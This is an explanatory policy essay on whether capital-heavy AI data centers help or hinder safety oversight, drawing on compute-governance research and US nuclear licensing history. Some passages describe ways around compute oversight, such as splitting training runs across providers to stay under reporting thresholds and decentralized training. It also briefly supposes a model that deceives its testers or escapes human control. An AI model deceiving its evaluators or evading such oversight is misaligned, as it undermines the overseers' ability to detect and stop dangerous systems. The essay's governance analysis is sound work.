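# Whether capital-heavy AI infrastructure makes safety oversight easier or harder

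## How large fixed investments could help or hinder oversight

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, by running it over enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both need computing capacity, or compute, and frontier developers need so much that single data centers now cost tens of billions of dollars. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on data centers in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. This spending is capital expenditure, which means spending on long-lived assets such as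 buildings, chips and power plants.

Some of these models may be dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by escaping human control. Safety oversight is the power of an outside body to examine, set conditions on, delay or stop the training or release of a model because of such dangers. A large investment could strengthen or weaken that power. A huge site that needs land, power and permits looks like a chokepoint, an unavoidable step that someone outside the project can block or set conditions on. But once the owner has paid for the site, they and perhaps officials too may be reluctant to let it stand idle.

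### Inside a frontier data center

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on the industry, gives the site's area as 875 acres, its cost as $32 billion for construction and equipment, and its construction time as about two years with a few thousand builders. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computers could draw 824 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. A typical nuclear power plant produces 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW).

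The computers stand in racks a little over two meters tall. A common type holds 72 Nvidia processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it from the chips to large chillers or cooling towers outside. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

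Most of the money spent on AI infrastructure goes into computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, relying on research by Bank of America, put the equipment's share higher, at about 80 percent. Owners replace this equipment every three to six years.

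Lead time is the time from the decision to build until the facility operates. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the first phase at Abilene took thirteen months. Connecting to the grid can take longer, with requests for more than 200 MW taking over 55 months to process, which is why many developers start with their own turbines.

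AI developers often don't own the data centers they use. Amazon owns the largest known site by power, a 1,037 MW facility in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. Oracle owns the site at Abilene. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI. A permit normally binds whoever builds or runs a facility, so a condition about dangerous models would bind the developer only if the facility's owner passed it on.

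A siting permit is official permission to build or run a facility at a particular place. Local authorities typically require building, water and air-quality permits, the last because backup generators and turbines pollute. A utility must also agree to supply a "large load", a customer whose demand is big enough to need special grid rules. These approvals cover the facility's construction, pollution, and water and power supply, but generally not what AI models its computers will train.

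### The case for compute as a chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. It argues that compute matters because developers have made models more capable largely by using more of it, and reports that the amount used in notable training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. It then gives four reasons why a government could control compute.

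Compute is detectable because a frontier cluster fills buildings the size of several football fields and needs a large power supply. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other people's access to it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but they have no such measure of a researcher's talent. Finally, its supply is concentrated. One company makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and other steps in the supply chain, such as making lithography machines, also depend on very few firms. Sastry and colleagues liken compute to uranium, another physical input that states learned to track.

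The Biden administration put part of this into practice in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government and share their safety test results. Owners had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster in a single data center that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The order gave the government no power to block these models or clusters, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

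Sastry and colleagues caution that finding a data center does not reveal which models are inside it. Identifying them requires the owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems. Training compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A county may also have no legal right to ask what a site's chips will train, even if it knows the site's capacity and can refuse it a building permit.

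### How outsiders track the sites

Outsiders can already detect AI data centers in practice. Epoch AI's public database covered 96 of them in late 2026, with a combined 15.1 GW of computer power. Its staff start with news reports, company announcements and local records, then turn to satellite pictures. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with fans, line of backup generators and electrical substation. In one case, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana.

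The number and diameter of a site's cooling fans also give an estimate of its power use, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power, its model's result was 77 to 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI has also made larger errors, such as an implausible first estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, where its staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

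Permit files add details that satellite images cannot show, such as each generator's capacity, the number of buildings still planned and sometimes the owner's name. Epoch AI notes that new low-resolution images arrive about every three days, so an observer can see soon afterward that land has been cleared. In the sample that Phillips-Robins and colleagues analyzed, US sites took an average of thirteen months after clearing to start up on their own power and twenty-five months on grid power. An authority that watched for cleared land would thus have a year or more to act.

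The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 MW can escape notice, and some Amazon buildings have no cooling equipment visible from above. Private analysts do similar work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions the firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its model to companies. But outsiders often cannot learn who rents the machines, which is the most important information for safety oversight.

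### Ways around the chokepoint

A developer that cannot get one very large site might use several smaller ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates the work across distant sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors pool their machines with no central coordinator.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run distributed across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity and connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of a batch of data for about five seconds. The sites would then exchange the resulting corrections around a ring, which takes under a quarter of a second, and update their copies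 before the next batch. Distributing the work would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of constructing the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get them, since many sites mean more permits and more points of failure, but it concludes that utilities are unlikely to stop AI from scaling up by refusing multi-gigawatt sites.

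Splitting one enormous project across 23 sites would weaken the bargaining position of a county or utility that hoped to negotiate over the whole project. A national government would lose much less leverage, because the same company would run every site and each site, at 300 to 800 MW, would be visible by satellite. The government's rules would need to count linked sites together, which the cluster definition in Executive Order 14110 did not do.

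Training a model across distant data centers is getting easier. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had trained a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly supply. The method can also use idle machines and mix older chips with newer ones. But the model was small compared with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which had two trillion parameters.

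Decentralized training would be the more serious threat, because there might be no large site to find. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI judged it technically feasible at frontier scale, but the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousand times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will. Based on the sizes of the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, it estimated that today's decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, which makes catching up this decade unlikely.

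*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, calling the assumption of central, identifiable training sites "increasingly fragile". It warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split deposits. It also cites a skeptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. Mueller's conclusion would follow if scattered ordinary machines could train frontier models. According to Epoch AI's figures, they cannot yet, mainly because nobody has gathered enough of them.

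Better algorithms weaken the chokepoint more surely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. For the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gathers figures of roughly three- to fourfold from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a research group. The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the least compute any model has yet needed to reach each level. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employs Barnett and advocates a halt to frontier development.) After three years, a training run that fills a 1 GW site today would need about 37 MW at the threefold rate, or about 5 kW, a small fraction of one rack, at the sixtyfold rate.

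On either estimate, large sites still matter for whoever reaches a new capability first, because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Control of sites gives time before others follow, though the estimates differ on how much. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* adds that developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, which does not require one giant cluster.

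Permits for new construction do not cover the AI compute that already exists. By late 2025 this was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), with less than 2 percent of it at the largest single site. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, about 60 percent of all the AI compute ever sold will at any time be less than a year old, so rules for new sites could soon cover most capacity. The remainder would still be large, and as Barnett points out, enough untracked chips could support a big training run however small their share of the total.

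Barnett also argues that a government has to use its control over giant sites before or during training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a cluster of only a few can run a copy of it, and the weights of the top openly published models fit in about a terabyte. Once someone has leaked or published a dangerous model, control over the sites does little to contain it.

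### Whether sunk capital strengthens the owner or the government

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that societies find early action hardest. He described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He concluded that decision-makers should favor technologies whose errors they can discover quickly and correct at low cost. Expensive plants with long lead times do badly on that test, because nobody finds out that the decision was wrong until the plant is running and the money has been spent.

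Frontier data centers partly fit this description. They take about two years to build, which is short for heavy infrastructure, and their chips age so fast that the owner has to decide every few years whether to spend most of the money again. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a developer that expands in tenfold steps can stop and reconsider at each one. Collingridge's dilemma does apply to the order of events, because developers learn what a model can do by training it, and they cannot train it until the site exists. Barnett also lists society's growing dependence on AI among the changes that would be difficult to reverse.

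Economists who study contracts expect an investor whose capital cannot be moved to be the weaker party. They use the term hold-up for using another party's sunk investment to extract better terms from it. Suppose a railway company builds a line to a single mine. It cannot move the line elsewhere, so the mine's owner can demand lower freight charges, and the railway will accept almost any rate that is better than leaving the line unused. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, extended the idea to governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government attracts a foreign mining company with low taxes, then raises its demands once the mine is working and the company cannot take it elsewhere. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply similar reasoning to compute, writing that a company with capital sunk in a country is easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate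 with than one that serves it from abroad.

A government has less leverage over the owner of an AI site than over the owner of a mine. About two-thirds of an AI site's cost is equipment that the owner could ship away if another site had the power to run it. The next investment also tends to be bigger than the last, so a government that pressures the owner of a finished site may lose the larger one it was hoping for. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Investors who expect such pressure also ask for guarantees before they build, so a government can probably impose unexpected safety conditions on finished sites only once or twice before every deal includes those guarantees.

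Which of the two effects is stronger depends on whether the government or the site's owner can better afford to leave the site idle. A national government with many sources of revenue can outlast an indebted owner, but a county that has come to rely on the site for much of its tax revenue cannot. Collingridge's argument therefore applies better to the county.

### Three pressures that people confuse

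People who worry about money already committed often confuse three different things, one of which is the sunk-cost fallacy. A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover, and the fallacy is to continue with something because of it. Suppose a developer has paid $30 billion for chips and then finds that its new model deceives its testers. The $30 billion is gone whether or not the developer releases the model, so it should compare only the future consequences of each choice, including what the chips can still earn.

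Fixed obligations are payments a firm will owe whether or not it uses the capacity. They include loan interest, leases, and take-or-pay contracts, which charge the buyer for agreed capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic's very large compute commitments include obligations of this kind. Strictly, a payment due either way should not affect the choice between releasing a model and holding it back, just as a sunk cost should not, but the risk of missing the payment should. A company with ample cash can hold back a model for six months and meet its payments from other income, while one that was counting on the model's revenue may default. Shareholders of a company close to default have little left to lose, so they may prefer a gamble whose worst outcomes would fall on other people. This pressure may be growing. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft,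 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would require them to draw on reserves or raise outside money.

Finally, officials are reluctant to strand an investment, meaning to leave it unused before it has paid for itself. Blocking a finished site would probably mean losing jobs and tax revenue, and it might also lead to a lawsuit for compensation or leave other customers paying for grid upgrades. Officials are right to weigh these future consequences against the danger from the model, but they make the same sunk-cost mistake as the developer if their only argument is that the state has already put in too much to turn back.

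Fixed payment obligations and the fear of stranded assets are the only pressures from large investments that can influence a decision-maker who reasons correctly, and better reasoning will not remove them. Contracts that suspend payments during a safety review would ease the pressure from fixed obligations, and earlier review would ease both pressures.

### What a delay costs, and when

The owner's losses from a delayed approval depend on when the delay occurs. Suppose a site costs $40 billion, including $30 billion for chips that the owner writes off over five years. The write-off is $6 billion a year, or about $16 million a day. If an authority delays approval after the chips are installed, they lose about that much value each day while earning nothing. Depreciation only records money already spent, but here it represents a real future loss, because newer chips reduce the rent that older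 ones can earn, and the owner can't recover the time the chips sit idle.

If the delay comes before the owner buys the chips, only the $10 billion of land, buildings and electrical works is idle. At a 6 percent cost of capital, that costs about $1.6 million a day, a tenth of the first figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an early delay may tie up little money at present. They expect this to change as operators sign longer contracts with chip designers, which could fix delivery dates in advance and leave chips in warehouses during a delay.

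Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a much larger cost of delay than the example's early figure. They modeled a 100 MW data center, about a tenth the size of today's largest, and found that a one-year delay in the United States would reduce its value by $543 million. Doubling electricity prices would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. They infer that a company should be willing to pay at least double the US power price to start a year sooner.

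The model adds up twelve years of income and costs, plus a resale value at the end. It assumes that the owner initially rents out each chip for about $10 an hour, keeps chips busy 70 percent of the time and replaces them every four years. It discounts future money at 6 percent a year, after inflation, giving a total value of roughly $10 billion. Most of the cost of delay comes from this discounting. At 6 percent, $10 billion received a year late is worth about $570 million less, which is close to the published figure. The model also postpones chip purchases along with the opening date, so its estimate applies to a delay that occurs before the chips are bought.

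The $1.6 million a day is the cost of money tied up in an empty building, whereas the Carnegie figure is profit that arrives later. Multiplying the Carnegie figure by ten for a gigawatt site gives a rough estimate of nearly $15 million a day. Even an early delay is therefore expensive for the developer, and after installation the chips also age while the profit is deferred. This gives an authority real bargaining power before construction, when a quick approval is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the applicant and a slow one leaves few assets idle.

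The Carnegie numbers are rough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates. Their model also discounts in whole years, which produces odd results, such as a cost of $353 million for a six-month delay, well over half the cost of a twelve-month delay. And because it values computing time at market rents, it leaves out what a frontier developer might lose by falling behind a rival.

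Both calculations estimate the cost of delaying an entire site. Delaying a single model would usually cost less. Most AI compute goes to inference, as Sastry and colleagues observe, so the chips could keep serving older models or other customers while testers examined the new one. The developer would still lose the extra income from the new model, which may be large.

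## Nuclear licensing: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island and Shoreham

Nuclear power offers the longest record of officials deciding whether an expensive plant at a fixed site is safe enough to run. For decades, US law required a company to get a construction permit before it started major work on a reactor, and an operating license before it produced power there. By the time officials considered the operating license, the company had spent almost all of the money needed to build the plant. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power, made both decisions until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work.

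### One approval before construction, one after

*Three Mile Island* (1980), the report of an inquiry that Rogovin and Frampton directed for the NRC, describes the licensing procedure of the 1970s. An applicant first submitted a preliminary safety analysis, which covered the site, an outline of the design, an emergency plan and any research still needed to settle a safety question. NRC staff reviewed it and wrote their own evaluation. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts then held a public hearing, which the law required even if nobody objected. After construction, the staff did a second full safety review, but this time a hearing was optional. The NRC compared each design with general criteria that amounted to engineering goals. It did not prescribe a particular design, and it had no precise test of whether a reactor was safe.

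This arrangement let companies start building before they had finished the design. Reactors were changing quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers expected to solve some problems during construction. In exchange, a company accepted that it might build a plant it could never legally run. According to Rogovin and Frampton, objectors rarely contested hearings in the 1960s but contested nearly every one in the 1970s.

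### Fermi 1 and Justice Douglas's dissent

Members of three labor unions were the first people to contest a reactor under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group led by Detroit Edison, applied to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. It was a fast breeder reactor, a new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Time magazine put its cost at $83 million. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing, although its advisory committee on reactor safety would not vouch for the plant.

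The unions objected, and after long hearings the AEC confirmed the permit in 1959. It found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. But it admitted that nobody had yet shown such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant radioactivity, and it expected research to settle the matter before the plant opened. In 1960 an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the AEC needed the same firm finding of safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine* (1961).

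Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had set up a step-by-step procedure and that the definitive finding of safety could wait until the last step. The unions feared that the AEC would not be able to ignore PRDC's enormous investment when deciding on the license. Brennan answered that the law gave the AEC no authority to consider the investment, and PRDC conceded this. The company was building "at its own risk" and knew it might lose all its money. Even with a license, its operators would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each.

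The majority also pointed out that investors had known about this risk from the start. While Congress was considering the Act, industry witnesses complained that a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then fail to get a license. One of them represented the group that later became PRDC. Congress left the provision alone, and the industry tried and failed to change it the following year. PRDC went ahead without a guarantee, although the theory of hold-up would predict that investors insist on one first.

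Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought that the AEC had to settle safety before it granted a construction permit. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side and no longer on the public's. That momentum would come from the desire to salvage the investment and from the regulator's concern for its own reputation: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He cited Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had proposed an amendment in 1954 requiring the AEC to complete its licensing procedures before issuing any construction permit. Humphrey expected considerable pressure to license a finished plant, and thought it would be justified. He withdrew the amendment after the bill's floor manager assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent. The majority read that exchange as being only about hearings and public notice.

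Brennan and Douglas disagreed about the law, but Douglas also predicted that officials would give way to the investment. Brennan, writing for the majority, replied only that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. A ban on considering the investment is hard to enforce, because an official influenced by the investment can describe the decision as an engineering judgment. But Douglas had no evidence for his prediction, because this was the first contested case and there was no record to draw on.

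The timing of the case helps his argument. The unions were challenging an approval meant to precede construction, but the court ruled almost five years after the AEC issued the permit, and PRDC had been building for most of that time. A victory for the unions would have stranded a partly built reactor. When objectors can challenge an early approval in court, the final decision may still come late unless construction stops during the case.

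The AEC licensed Fermi 1 for tests at very low power in 1963 and for higher power in December 1965. The reactor first supplied electricity in August 1966. That October, while the operators were raising its power, metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel came loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to some of the fuel. Two fuel assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release reached the surroundings. Repairs took almost four years. The reactor then performed poorly, and PRDC decided in 1972 to close it for good.

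The accident doesn't prove Douglas right, because neither it nor its cause shows that the AEC knew about the loose plates or seriously doubted the design, and granted the license because so much money was at stake. A strict safety review in 1956 might have missed the fault, since it lay in a detail of the final design. The slow increase in power that the majority had relied on probably reduced the danger, because a reactor that has run only briefly and at low power contains much less radioactive material.

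Later cases test his prediction better, and the results are mixed. In November 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction at Zimmer, an almost complete reactor in Ohio, because of poor quality control. Its owners had spent well over a billion dollars, and in 1984 they decided to convert it into a coal plant. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license to Byron, a nearly finished plant in Illinois, because it did not trust the contractors' inspections. It was the first outright refusal of its kind. An appeal board reopened the case, the owner carried out more inspections, and Byron got its license. Regulators could stop a nearly finished plant, but they usually found a way for the owner to fix the problem and open it. A good regulator would do the same when money can fix the problem, so the approvals alone cannot show how much the investment influenced the decisions.

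### Three Mile Island 2 and the end of the tax year

The owners of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, applied for a construction permit in 1968, received it in 1969 and obtained the operating license in February 1978, so the reactor had both approvals before its most disputed deadline. The main operating company, Metropolitan Edison, declared the reactor in commercial operation on December 30, 1978. Three months later, on March 28, 1979, the reactor had what the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. The operators did not realize that the reactor was losing its cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

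Critics soon alleged that the company had rushed to put the reactor into service before the end of 1978. "Commercial operation" is a financial status, meaning that a utility treats a plant as a working part of its system. It required no further approval from the NRC, but it affected taxes and the rates that customers paid. In a chapter on the allegation, Rogovin and Frampton identified tax and rate incentives to finish by year's end, and actions at the plant that reflected the resulting time pressure. But they concluded that the evidence did not show that these actions had compromised the reactor's safety.

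That conclusion leaves room for doubt, since failing to show harm is weaker than showing that there was none. Still, there was a simpler explanation for the accident. The President's Commission emphasized the operators' inadequate training, confusing procedures, and complacency at the utility and the NRC. Rogovin and Frampton also listed about a dozen earlier warnings. In September 1977, five months before the NRC licensed Three Mile Island 2, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there misread the situation in much the same way. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about it that November. The NRC made its final decision late enough to use this information, but nobody had connected it to the plant under review, and a second approval is useful only if the people who grant it know what to look for.

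The NRC staff later considered whether financial pressure makes nuclear operators less safe in general. In *Financial Disincentives to Safety*, they accepted that some such pressures exist but judged the effect to be small. They argued that operators must obey detailed technical limits to keep their licenses, and that a company might gain little by taking risks compared with the cost of losing the plant and cleaning up after an accident.

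Three Mile Island is evidence for the second argument and against the first. According to the GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, the accident brought the owners close to a financial crisis and left them with a bill of $500 million to $600 million for cleanup and repairs. But Metropolitan Edison had broken one of the technical limits, a license requirement to shut the reactor down if too much cooling water was leaking from an unknown source. Before the accident, operators manipulated the leak tests, so the reactor kept running. The ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984* covers the company's guilty plea over those tests. The pressure to keep the reactor running had little to do with the original decision to license it. That pressure lasts as long as the plant does, because an idle reactor loses money every day.

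### Shoreham, a finished plant that never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in 1965 that it would build a reactor at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York, for $65 million to $75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) records how the estimate grew.

| Date of estimate | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 |
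| 1969, for a larger reactor | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973, when construction began | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final figures | $5.6 billion | Major construction finished in 1983 |

LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety requirements that kept changing during construction. Interest accounted for $2 billion of the total. The state's utility regulator attributed $1.4 billion to mistakes by LILCO's managers.

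One of the changing requirements gave local officials a way to intervene. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to have an evacuation plan drawn up with state and local governments, according to Westfair Online. States can otherwise reject a nuclear plant because it costs too much or because they don't need the power, but radiation safety is a federal matter and they can't set their own standard for it. Suffolk County at first worked with LILCO on a plan. In 1983 its legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated after an accident, according to Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy*, and the county withdrew. Governor Mario Cuomo would not approve LILCO's plan either. LILCO's supporters sued, but a federal court ruled in March 1985 that the county was free to refuse, according to the law reporter ELR's summary of the case, *Citizens for an Orderly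 Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1985).

In August 1985, with the NRC's permission, LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5 percent of its capacity rather than wait for the dispute to end. The company's managers told the Comptroller's staff that they had expected a full license and thought further delay would only add to the cost. Even a test at that level makes the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive, so it made the plant more expensive to abandon. Disposing of the contaminated fuel eventually cost $115 million.

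The federal government looked for a way to license Shoreham without Suffolk County's cooperation. In the memo *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, White House lawyer John Roberts (1986) explained that the NRC required an exercise to test the evacuation plan and that the county refused to join it. Federal officials tested LILCO's plan that year without the county and approved it. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant based on the owner's own evacuation plan. It gave Shoreham a license to run at full power on April 20, 1989.

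By then LILCO had agreed never to use it. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had increased opposition on Long Island, and that July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy LILCO and close Shoreham. LILCO was short of money, and lawsuits threatened to bankrupt it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that a tentative settlement in May 1988 included a clause that would keep the reactor from running above its test level even if the NRC licensed it. Under the final agreement of February 1989, a state agency acquired the plant for one dollar, according to *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012). In return, the state arranged for LILCO to charge higher rates and recover its credit rating. New York's highest court upheld the agreement in a decision published by Leagle.

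The refusal to plan an evacuation therefore delayed Shoreham's license by several years but did not prevent it. Richard Kessel, who later led the power authority, told Long Island Press that without the state's deal "that plant would have operated commercially". The refusal left LILCO paying interest on a finished plant that earned nothing, until the company preferred to settle. This is a fairly pure case of hold-up. The local officials' bargaining power came from the same timing that Douglas had feared, but they wanted the plant to fail.

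The public paid for most of this victory. Shareholders bore the $1.4 billion that regulators had attributed to mismanagement, and customers were left to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years. Shoreham added $424 to the average household's electricity bills in 1994. LILCO also reported paying $965 million to close and decommission the plant, including $418 million in taxes and payments in place of taxes. Because of those tax payments, local governments did not immediately lose the revenue they had expected from the plant, which may have made it easier for them to keep opposing it.

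Shoreham also gives some support to Douglas's prediction, because the federal regulator, the NRC, changed its rules while a finished plant was waiting and then approved the plant. The NRC argued, reasonably, that local officials would help residents in a real emergency whatever they had said beforehand. But it might have felt less need to make that argument if the county had objected in 1973, when LILCO had barely started to build.

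### The combined license

In April 1989, the month it licensed Shoreham, the NRC adopted new rules, 10 CFR Part 52, that moved most of the approval to the start of the process. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes efforts to streamline licensing that went back to the aftermath of the accident. Congress confirmed the new rules by law in 1992. They created a combined license, which authorizes a company to build a reactor and, if it meets conditions set in advance, to operate it. A company can also ask the NRC to approve a site or a standard design separately, even before deciding to build.

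The company has to submit an essentially complete design and its emergency plans before construction, so a county that objects to an evacuation plan can raise the issue before the company has spent billions of dollars. The license also lists inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform, each with a criterion for passing, which might be how much water a pump must deliver. The company may load the fuel once the NRC finds that the finished reactor meets all of the criteria.

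Opponents can ask for another hearing at that point, but on much narrower grounds. They have to present initial evidence that the plant has failed or will fail one of the listed criteria, and that the failure would endanger the public. They cannot reargue whether the design was a good idea. Under the older system, the owner of a finished plant had to demonstrate its safety again, whereas the combined license shifts much of that burden to whoever wants to stop the plant.

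This arrangement makes it harder to use new information that arrives during construction. In February 2012 the NRC voted four to one to issue its first combined licenses, for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licenses did not require the company to make all the safety changes prompted by the March 2011 Fukushima accident before the reactors opened. The NRC could still order changes later, and it issued new safety orders to nuclear plants the following month. But once a design is approved, the burden of proof generally shifts from the company to the regulator, which has to show that public safety requires a change or that the plant breaks existing rules.

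The final checks do matter. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that builders at Vogtle had not properly separated some electrical cables, so a single fault could have disabled both a safety system and its backup. The company had to correct the work. The NRC did not authorize fuel loading at the first unit until August 2022, more than ten years after it granted the license. Advance approval reduced the legal risk of a late refusal but did not make the plant quick to build.

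### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to shorten reviews before construction and limit them once construction begins. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, justified this partly by the electricity needs of industries such as AI. It directed the NRC to decide on applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months, and to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants so that a long review would cost the agency money. It also called for stringent limits on when the NRC may demand design changes after construction begins. Proposed rules were due by February 2026 and final ones by November 2026.

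The provision on design changes matters most here. It protects the owner's investment during the period that worried Douglas by making it harder for the regulator to act on anything it learns between the pouring of the first concrete and the loading of fuel. This may do little harm if the early review is thorough, but if that review is also shortened, the regulator has less chance to find a problem at either stage.

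The order also created a faster path for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested. The NRC is to examine only the new risks of commercial use, not those that the testing department has already addressed. A separate order issued the same day set up a program in which the Department of Energy itself authorizes test reactors, with the goal of having at least three running by July 4, 2026. The department also promotes nuclear power, so the program partly restores the arrangement under which the AEC approved Fermi 1, with one agency both promoting and authorizing reactors.

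An executive order can't amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC must still find that a reactor will adequately protect the public. Both licensing procedures remain available. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, chose the older two-step procedure for its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and applied for a construction permit in March 2024. A company with a new type of reactor has much the same reason to choose this procedure as PRDC had in 1956. It can start building while it finishes the design, at the risk of being refused an operating license later.

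### Where a reactor differs from a data center

A reactor's main hazard is the radioactive material in its core, which stays at the site unless an accident releases it. Before fuel is loaded, the plant endangers only its construction workers, so officials can control almost all of the danger with one decision about whether the company may load fuel and start the reactor. They can also draw a circle around the plant and identify the people most at risk, which is why an evacuation plan made sense and why Suffolk County had a strong claim to be heard.

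Local refusal at Shoreham removed the local hazard, but the danger from an AI model doesn't stay near the computers that trained it. A county near the data center is at no greater risk than anywhere else. Refusing a permit would mostly change where the data center is built, since the developer may train the same model in the next state.

Officials would also be examining something different. In 1956 the AEC had at least an outline of one reactor, which its owner intended to run for decades. When a developer applies to build a data center, the models it will train there do not exist yet, and the site will probably run many over its life. Even a finding as cautious as the AEC's, that a plant of this "general type" could be safe, would mean little for a building that can run almost any model. To control the models through approvals, officials would have to approve each one when the developer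 is about to train or release it.

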